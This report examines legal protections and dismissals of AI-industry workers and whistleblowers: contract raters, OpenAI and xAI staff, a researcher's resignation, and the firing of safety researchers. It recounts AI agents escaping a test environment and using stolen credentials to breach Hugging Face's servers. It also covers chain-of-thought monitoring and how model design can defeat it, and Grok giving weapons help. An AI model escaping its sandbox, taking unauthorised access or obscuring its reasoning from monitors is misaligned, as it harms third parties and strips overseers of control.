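In August 2025 GlobalLogic cut more than 200 raters. Some workers saw this as part of the same retaliation, but the company had already laid off hundreds of people in the first months of the year, so it may simply have needed fewer raters. Internal documents seen by *WIRED* suggested that GlobalLogic was also training an AI system that could do the rating itself.

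### How the risks differ from a researcher's

Someone who works 40 hours a week for a full year earns about $33,000 at $16 an hour and about $4,600 at Motaung's $2.20. Ganz and Koch give a median pay for Anthropic's engineers that is about 17 times the first figure and 120 times the second. Living costs are lower in Nairobi, but people on these wages can rarely save enough to wait four years for a court. They have no equity that an employer could threaten to take, so they don't face Kokotajlo's choice, but they also have nothing to sell if they lose the job.

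The contracts are also easier to end. One GlobalLogic rater told *WIRED* that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave. Sawyer said people learned of a layoff when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. An employer that replaces staff this often can dismiss a critic without giving a reason, which leaves the critic with little evidence of retaliation.

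Dismissal can also force moderators recruited from abroad to leave the country. BHRRC cites a report that migrant moderators who lost their jobs would have to leave Kenya and so lose access to the court hearing their case. A researcher on an H-1B visa is in a similar position but has a better chance of finding another sponsor.

A worker who has signed an NDA with an intermediary may not know whether it also protects the client's secrets, or which company could sue her. She may have no way to reach the client's engineers, who could fix a dangerous model, and her own employer has a commercial reason not to pass on bad news about a client's product. If the client has not published its whistleblowing policy, she also cannot tell whether she may use its reporting channel.

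Contractors also get less from publicity. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) uses a changed name for a Sama moderator to protect his safety, and an Ethiopian moderator spoke to DW anonymously. Anonymity protects them from reprisals but keeps them from building the kind of reputation that brought Gebru job offers and foundation money. Reporters also don't always take an interest. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) recalls complaining in August 2025 that the *Guardian* was asking whether AI can suffer instead of investigating "the real people behind AI". The newspaper published a long investigation of Google's raters the next month.

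### Protection for collective action

Raters may be freer than senior researchers to speak about pay and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over these issues, whether or not they have a union. An employer that lets staff discuss non-work subjects at work must generally let them discuss wages too. The Act covers most raters, but it probably excluded Gebru as a supervisor. It also covers junior researchers, though a warning about what a model can do is less likely to count as a complaint about working conditions.

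That limit on subject matter applies to raters too. The Act would protect a group of them who complained that disturbing material was making them ill, or that impossible quotas forced them to rush. It would probably not protect a rater who told a reporter that the model gives instructions for making a weapon, unless she could tie the warning to her colleagues' working conditions. GlobalLogic also planned to have low-level team leaders oversee performance reviews. Workers who are given enough authority over their colleagues can become supervisors, whom the Act does not protect.

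Enforcement is weak. The NLRB can order an employer to reinstate someone with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. For much of 2025 the board lacked the quorum it needs to decide cases, because President Trump had fired one of its members. In Kenya, Motaung has not got his job back, even though the constitution protects the right to unionise.

The client can also stay out of the dispute. Wait called Google's use of contractors "a union-busting tool in and of itself", since each contractor's staff may have to bargain separately and Google can cancel the contract of any firm whose workers win. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google must join another contractor, Accenture Flex, in bargaining over the working conditions of writers and design analysts there. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*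 (2026) explains that Google, which denies employing them, can now contest the ruling in court. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) welcomed the ruling and said that many contract staff work solely for Google. If the courts uphold the ruling, GlobalLogic's raters could argue that Google is their employer too.

### Whistleblower laws that cover contractors

A rater on GlobalLogic's payroll in California could use section 1102.5 against GlobalLogic after reporting a violation of law, but an independent contractor could not. Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a listed company's contractors, as the Supreme Court held in 2014, but only if they report fraud or a breach of securities rules. SB 53's catastrophic-risk protections cover a developer's own safety staff but not contractors. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover both employees and independent contractors.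 The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. US employment laws generally do not apply to work done abroad, so the US statutes would probably not have helped Motaung or the people who labelled the smart-glasses footage.

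## Two contested dismissals: an OpenAI executive and an xAI engineer

Ryan Beiermeister and Devin Kim had far more power at work than contractors who label data or moderate content. Beiermeister was a vice president at OpenAI. Kim led a team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and could take his concerns to Musk in person. xAI fired Kim in September 2025, and OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026. Both had raised safety concerns in the weeks before they were fired. Managers at both companies gave other reasons. Kim has sued, and his case shows how a California court decides whether to accept an employer's explanation.

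### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for mature conversations. Beiermeister, who led product policy, spoke out against it, according to TechSpot. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had also raised concerns about child safety.

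OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was firing her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She does not appear to have sued, and neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider judge which account is true.

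If the accusation against Beiermeister was true, OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss her. California employers must take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, and the law protects a colleague who complains of it from retaliation, as it does a whistleblower. Her criticism of a product did not entitle OpenAI to ignore his complaint. But companies usually keep such investigations confidential, so a company that wanted to get rid of a critic could use a complaint as cover. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one could prove the firing was retaliation. That may be too pessimistic about a lawsuit, in which Beiermeister could demand documents that OpenAI need not show the press. But almost none of her former colleagues could establish that it was retaliation when deciding whether to speak up themselves.

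She would also have to show that the law protected what she said. Adult content is generally legal, so opposing it is not in itself a report of a violation. A warning that the product would help people make sexual images of children, for example, would have a much better claim to protection.

### Devin Kim's warnings about Grok

Kim's claims are public in much more detail because he filed a complaint in a California state court on June 9, 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) gives only his side, and no court has yet ruled on whether his allegations are true.

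Kim moved from Korea to the United States at age four. Before xAI, he worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, which produces training data for AI models. He says he chose xAI partly because Musk had warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Before accepting, he asked to speak to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. He joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees, and lived in the office for his first four months. He built the software that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead a team under Jimmy Ba, one of its co-founders.

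Kim says he began warning colleagues that month about Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| Date | What Kim says he raised | Whom he told |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI gave safety too few resources | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; he raised similar issues with Ba |
| July 2025 | xAI should test Grok more strictly for biological risks and train it to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
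| August 2025 | Grok systematically discriminated against some racial groups | The legal department and others; Ba received a copy of the report |
| September 12, 2025 | Progress on the safety project | Musk |

According to Kim, Ba was hostile, calling AI safety "useless" and saying that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened.

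In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counter a supposed political bias instead of fixing the model's training. After the incident, he moved to the safety team full-time and continued a study of Grok's biases that he had begun with Hendrycks in June.

When Kim briefed Musk on Friday, September 12, Musk told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks planned to present their work to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks told Ba there was no basis for the decision. A human resources representative took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. Kim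 wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

### The lawsuit and the companies' response

Kim makes five claims. Two are for retaliation under California Labor Code sections 1102.5 and 98.6, which overlap. He also claims that the firing violated public policy, which is illegal in California even when employment is at-will, and that it was an unfair business practice. Finally, he claims that xAI broke its duty to deal fairly with him by firing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He wants lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress, and punitive damages. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is also a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026 and took on its liabilities.

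Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). That October, the New York City Council subpoenaed the company to testify after it missed an earlier hearing on AI safety. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages the company's government relations, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's firing and his allegations. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters afterwards, "I believe she is lying even under oath" (quoted in Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). Castillo Madrid may never have dealt with an engineer's dismissal, but Kim's lawsuit had been in the news for four months.

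Kim told the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there. Menin has proposed a city law that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies that break the law. News coverage of the hearing mentioned no ruling in Kim's lawsuit.

### How an employee proves retaliation in California

California Labor Code section 1102.6 sets out a two-step test. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence (highly probable) that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had reported nothing.

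The California Supreme Court applied this test in 2022 to the case of Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer. Lawson had reported his supervisor for telling him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shade so the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. The company fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext, a false reason given to hide the real one. The California court held that he did not have to. An employee can therefore win even if the employer's complaint about her work is partly true.

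Kim must first show that section 1102.5 protected his warnings. His managers and the head of the legal department were the right people to tell, but he also needed reasonable cause to believe that xAI was violating a law. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite a federal ban on distributing instructions for weapons. That offence requires knowing that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime, and a chatbot's developer rarely knows this about a user. They also cite a California statute under which AI systems "should" not discriminate, which is closer to a statement of principle than a prohibition.

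Their better argument is probably that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. The law bars companies from misrepresenting their products, so this argument turns a complaint about a dangerous model into one about deception. A court would want to know whether Kim believed this at the time or his lawyers thought of it later. His August report to the legal department helps him because it suggests he already saw Grok's bias as a legal problem. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect too late to help him.

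Kim must then show that his warnings contributed to Ba's decision. His evidence includes Ba's remarks about safety, Ba's copy of the August report and the timing. He also says that Ba made and withdrew several false accusations at the meeting, and that Hendrycks told him that night that Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal. Courts let juries treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext.

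This evidence has weaknesses. Kim does not say in the complaint what the accusations were, and Hendrycks would have to testify about his own conversation with Ba. Hendrycks also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president about a week before he sued, so xAI's lawyers could question Hendrycks's neutrality. But by Kim's account, Hendrycks objected to the firing immediately, nine months before that appointment.

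If Kim gets that far, xAI must prove that Ba would have fired him anyway. "Not working out" could mean that the project was late or that Kim was doing it badly. xAI could support that with missed deadlines, critical reviews from before September 15, or examples of other employees it had fired for similar failings. But if Ba meant that he disliked what the project was finding, his reason for firing Kim was not independent of Kim's reports. Kim's promotion and the praise for his software count in his favour, but he earned them in an earlier role. By September he had worked full-time on safety for about two months, and xAI could argue that he was good at building software but had turned out to be a poor safety researcher. Without records from the time, xAI would struggle to show that this was highly probable.

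### Why timing alone cannot settle these cases

Since 2024, section 98.6 has created a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The employer can rebut it with evidence of another reason. Kim's August report and his briefing to Musk both fall well within that period.

The timing of a dismissal is less informative for safety staff than for most employees, because raising concerns is part of their work. Kim describes so many warnings that a dismissal in almost any month between December 2024 and September 2025 would have come within 90 days of one. xAI can also ask why Ba tolerated the complaints for nine months if they were his reason for firing Kim. Kim's best answer is that his audience had changed. Ba fired him the working day after he briefed Musk, when he was about to address the rest of the leadership.

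Ba may also have fired Kim out of embarrassment over Musk's questions about model evaluation. A jury could still call the firing retaliation if Kim's findings had prompted those questions. It would have less reason to do so if Ba and Kim were only competing for influence over how xAI tested its models. Kim does not allege that Ba knew what Musk had said to Kim on Friday.

Both sides can also manipulate a presumption based on dates. A manager who knows about the 90 days can wait until they have passed while collecting criticism of the employee's work. An employee who expects to lose her job can make a safety complaint so that the firing looks like a reprisal.

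OpenAI fired Beiermeister a few weeks after she objected to adult mode, and that timing fits both reprisal and an ordinary investigation of her colleague's complaint. It would help to know whether he complained before or after she objected, whether the people who judged his complaint knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. If it had only warned them, then even if she had discriminated against him, it would be difficult to argue that OpenAI would have fired her without her objections.

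### How arbitration could change the case

Kim has asked for a jury trial. If his contract requires arbitration, xAI could ask the court to send the dispute to a private hearing, where an arbitrator would decide it instead of a judge or jury. His complaint does not mention an arbitration clause, though many US employers include one.

California judges have limited grounds for refusing to send a dispute to arbitration. Bensinger (2025), ruling on an unrelated dispute, listed them: there is no written agreement, the company has waived its right to arbitrate, there are grounds for rescinding the agreement, or related litigation could lead to conflicting rulings. In another case, San Mateo County Superior Court issued a tentative ruling that sent workers' claims against the staffing firm Actalent and the self-driving car company Zoox to arbitration, paused the lawsuit, and dismissed the workers'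 group claims. Losing group claims would most hurt contract staff who can barely afford a lawyer, because a group can share the legal costs.

An arbitrator would apply the same two-step test to Kim's Labor Code claims, but Kim would probably get fewer documents from xAI than he would in court, and much of the evidence about Ba's motives is likely to be in the company's messages and personnel files. The public might never learn what the documents showed. If the arbitrator misread the law, a court would generally have to let the decision stand.

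Arbitration also has advantages for employees. It is often quicker than a trial, and in California an employer that requires it must normally pay the arbitrator. An employee with no savings might prefer a private decision within a year to waiting several years for a public trial.

California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job. A federal appeals court blocked it in 2023, finding that federal arbitration law overrode it. Congress could still change the federal rule, and Sayidali and colleagues note that current federal proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers would bar arbitration clauses signed before a dispute begins.

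### What their seniority secured

Kim could brief the chief executive on a safety problem and phone a senior adviser while a manager was firing him. Few employees could do either, yet he still lost his job within an evening. He says he also lost unvested equity, though he doesn't put a value on it. He sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, which Reuters called the largest ever. The date gave him some leverage, since a company about to sell shares to the public has reason to avoid bad publicity, but it isn't evidence for or against his account.

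Kim's reputation helped him more after his dismissal. Within nine months he was running a non-profit in his own field, and he later had a city council's attention. Someone a year into a first job could have given the same warnings without gaining either the role or the attention.

Beiermeister's dismissal made national news because of her rank, and the accusation against her appeared in the headlines. Reporters would probably have ignored a junior employee fired for the same stated reason. That employee would have had less help challenging OpenAI's account, but future employers could not have found the accusation by searching for her name.

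## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026

Ryan Beiermeister and Devin Kim raised concerns inside their companies, which then fired them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before going public, so the company could not fire him for what he said. On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced his departure in seven posts on X. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and then spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from vast amounts of text. Unlike most of the prominent researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings, he had worked on making the models more capable rather than on safety. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he "definitely" regretted that work.

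### What Coxon said

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and can design its own successors. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he said OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any rival to act responsibly.

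Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but told him privately that they were afraid. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports his suggestion that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary if companies and governments could not agree to slow down.

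Coxon left because of broader concerns about AI, not a single discovery. He told Booth that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control. One sign of the speed was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company ran about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours to solve it. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, which he took as clear evidence of the lack of control.

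The first post had 169 million views within five days. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 drew 6 million views, and a resignation post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Each post had fewer readers than views, since one person can view a post several times.

### Dissent without a disclosure

Coxon's posts were public dissent, though several news outlets called him a whistleblower. He acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets, according to Gizmodo. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

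He also did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The closest he came to a disclosure was claiming that executives, whom he did not name, were more frightened in private than in public.

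If Coxon had posted the same words as an employee, whistleblower law would probably not have protected him, because his posts alleged no violation of law and were addressed to the public. Coxon and Kim both testified to the New York City Council. Section 1102.5 covers testimony at a public hearing, but only if it reveals a violation of law.

The companies' plans to go public could change this for people who stayed. Nolan points out that a company must tell investors about its risks in its prospectus. An employee who reasonably believed that a prospectus concealed what executives feared could report it to the SEC as a possible securities violation. Coxon's claim would be a weak basis for such a report, given what Amodei and Altman had already signed.

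### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay six months before any equity vested, so he left with no Anthropic equity. He still held equity in OpenAI. He did not say how much the equity at either company was worth.

Based on Ganz and Koch's estimate of the median equity paid to Anthropic's engineers, the first six months would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, though Coxon's award could have been quite different. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, but nothing suggests that he had one.

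He had already worked two-thirds of the time needed for the first instalment, so part of his loss was pay for work he had done. Later instalments would have paid for work he now won't do, and anyone who resigns gives those up.

By the dates he gave, his first equity would have vested in early November. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on November 19 and rose 17% on the first day ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). By December 4 they stood about 45% above the offer price ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", Fortune, December 2026). Shares worth $150,000 at the offer price would then have been worth about $217,000, although companies usually bar staff from selling for some months after a listing. He may also have missed a larger gain between joining and the listing, but outsiders cannot calculate it without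 knowing how many shares Anthropic had promised him.

Coxon knew about the planned flotation when he resigned, as the press was already reporting that Anthropic hoped to list in October at a value approaching $2 trillion. His leaving then is good evidence that he was not trying to inflate the share price. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

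Coxon's OpenAI equity reduced his risk. In 2024, OpenAI had stopped threatening to cancel departing employees' vested equity, so he could criticise the company without expecting to lose his. But until OpenAI lists its shares, he can probably sell only in the occasional sales the company organises, and by September the listing had slipped towards 2027.

### Colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night, saying Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.) Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

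Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and paddo reports that two OpenAI safety staff also said the companies should slow down.

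These replies made Coxon harder to dismiss. His colleagues could confirm what people at the companies believed, though they could not prove that AI would kill anyone. Hubinger's percentage was a personal estimate, as Hinton's had been.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development, and the next day he said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban and wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and he left Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

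Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had already been drafting the bill, so Coxon did not prompt it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "scary as hell".

### Criticism of his argument and his motives

Besides proposing the temporary ban, Coxon told Booth that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to develop their successors. He did not say how governments would enforce either measure. Forlini's (2026) complaint that he did not explain what anyone should do about the danger is therefore only partly fair.

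The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) raised a more serious objection in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepted that Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies thought, but not to predict human extinction, and said Coxon had given no detailed argument for that prediction. Marcus also argued that years of such warnings had attracted investors and made the companies richer. Coxon's warning could have had this effect even if he was sincere.

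Marcus nevertheless defended Coxon against personal attacks, including false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a post in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". According to another account, which paddo attributes to the Daily Caller, he joined in July. Neither claim fits what Coxon told Mills. If he had joined in July, equity that vests after six months would have vested in January at the earliest, not November. Coxon's own figures are consistent with each other, though Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed them.

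The dispute matters little to his main claim, because he wrote that he had spent a combined three years at the two companies, and Marcus puts more than two of those years at OpenAI. It matters more to his statements about Anthropic, since four months is a short time to judge a company's culture.

Other critics objected to the timing. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He had evidently planned the announcement with at least one newspaper. People and organisations with news often do this, and it does not show that anyone else directed him.

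Some people also called him a Democratic operative. Marcus found no real evidence for this, and paddo described claims about funding from AI safety groups as thin, though nobody had answered them. Coxon did tell Booth that he admired the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo founded, and hoped to do similar work after resigning, but that is weak evidence that AI safety groups arranged his resignation.

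### Leaving compared with staying and speaking

Before he resigned, Coxon talked to many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed the industry was taking serious risks. He thought most of them stayed because of a kind of fatalism. They expected the race to continue without them and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic and agreed with Coxon in public. They kept their salaries and could still influence the research, but Anthropic could have dismissed them, a risk Coxon had avoided by resigning. The company's head of alignment science wrote "We do not yet have a plan", an awkward statement to make two months before the company's share listing.

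Their seniority probably helped. Anthropic would have found Hubinger hard to replace, and firing him for admitting a danger that its chief executive also acknowledged would have looked absurd. Coxon told Booth that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly, and that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked more. A junior researcher at a more guarded company could not assume that she was as free to speak as Hubinger.

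Coxon could speak without fear of dismissal, but he gave up his income and his access to new information, so his knowledge of the company will go out of date. Hubinger, by contrast, could report next year that there was still no plan. Anthropic had publicly dropped non-disparagement clauses from severance agreements, which made Coxon less likely to face the choice OpenAI had given Kokotajlo. He would still have had to keep Anthropic's secrets under any NDA he had signed.

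Meredith Whittaker argued after Hinton left Google that employees have more power when they stay and collectively refuse work. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed but kept working, so neither tested her claim.

### The July petition

On July 28, 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff at several AI companies warned in a joint petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI might soon automate AI research and improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

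SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Joshua Achiam, who had called the Right to Warn letter a serious error two years earlier, also signed. The new petition contained no request for a right to reveal confidential information.

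Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of names from each company on the petition's website that first evening with the company's approximate number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
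| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Most staff did not sign, and fear is only one possible reason. Some will have disagreed with the petition, while others may not have seen it or may do work that has little to do with AI research. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have feared the company's reaction, or the organisers may have had few contacts there.

### Whether signing in a group protects people

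In principle, a petition lowers the risk to each person who signs, because an employer can quietly dismiss one critic, but Anthropic could not dismiss 546 people without crippling its research. A petition also shows staff how many colleagues agree with them, which they may not discover if everyone waits for someone else to speak.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a poor test of this because its signatories had little to fear. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so a junior researcher at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

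In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff signed an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which called for limits on military uses of AI. Their employers were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the government was trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Signing this letter was riskier because it meant opposing a contract that their managers might want, so safety in numbers would have mattered more to them.

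Acting as a group has not protected everyone. The Sama moderators in Nairobi say they lost their jobs for petitioning about their working conditions. Sama's client could move the work to another contractor, whereas OpenAI could not easily replace hundreds of experienced researchers. At Google, about 20,000 people joined the 2018 Walkout, but two of its organisers reported retaliation. Group action seems to protect people best when they are hard to replace, and to protect those who only join better than those who organise.

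Federal labour law probably does not protect a petition about international AI policy, but California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities, and its courts have read "political" broadly. A researcher there who asks the government for a new policy may therefore be safer than one who criticises her manager's decision to release a model.

Signing in a group also limits what people can say. Mowshowitz thought the petition's careful wording was why so many important people signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". The petition didn't mention extinction or a ban, and Coxon raised both six weeks later. If he had needed 1,000 colleagues to approve his posts, he would probably have had to cut the parts that people noticed most.

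### What Coxon's case shows about junior staff

Coxon had a much larger audience than Leike, though Leike was a far more senior researcher, so a person does not need high rank to be heard. paddo thinks the posts spread because senior people confirmed them. That probably helped, but Hubinger replied so soon that the effect of his support is hard to separate from that of the posts themselves. Readers had also spent the summer hearing about AI models that broke into other companies' systems. The same posts a year earlier might have drawn a tenth of the attention.

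He was junior only compared with people such as Leike and Hubinger. Marcus called it absurd to describe him as entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Few people know how to train frontier models, so he could probably find another well-paid job if he changed his mind about leaving the industry. He probably also had savings from three years of pay at two AI companies, though he has not published his finances.

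A researcher who resigned four months into her first job, before any equity vested, would have given up a similar instalment without OpenAI equity or several years' pay to fall back on. If she needed a sponsored visa, she would have had to find a new sponsor quickly, which would have been harder if she planned to leave the industry, as Coxon did.

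## OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, October 2026

On October 1, 2026, about three weeks after Jacob Coxon's posts, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Coxon had addressed the general public and revealed no secrets, whereas OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. The press reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. They deny breaking any rules and say that talking to such organisations was part of their work.

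### The Hugging Face incident and METR's investigation

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, according to an oversight letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access to investigate, which critics called too little. METR published its report on August 26. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

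Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, had asked OpenAI to explain the incident. A follow-up letter from Casar's office (2026) notes that OpenAI's August 31 reply pointed him to assessments by the outside investigators METR and Redwood, among other documents. A month later, OpenAI fired the person who had answered METR's technical questions.

### Models whose reasoning people can read

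The three researchers knew each other's work before they joined OpenAI. Together they had started a position paper, written with people from several companies, on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The paper called this monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", because a change in how developers design or train models could make the reasoning unreadable.

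By 2026, OpenAI's own documentation described GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preventing further losses of monitorability. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, described the three researchers as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

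The researchers' subject made it unusually hard to separate a safety concern from a trade secret. An outside expert has to know something about a new design to judge whether it will hide a model's reasoning, and such designs are among the most valuable things a frontier AI company owns.

### From a news article to three dismissals

In September 2026 a news article claimed that Astra used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. This was apparently the article in *The Information* that the researchers later denied leaking. OpenAI treated it as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The company had other reasons to worry about secrecy, as an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive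 meeting room had been arrested before the dismissals.

That month OpenAI's security team called Wang, Korbak and Balesni into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It found that some of them had sent him messages set to delete automatically after a fixed time.

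California generally forbids employers from asking for access to employees' personal messages, but makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI could probably rely on that exception. But such a search could also reveal a protected disclosure to the company it concerned, if the employee had used the same phone to contact a regulator or a lawyer.

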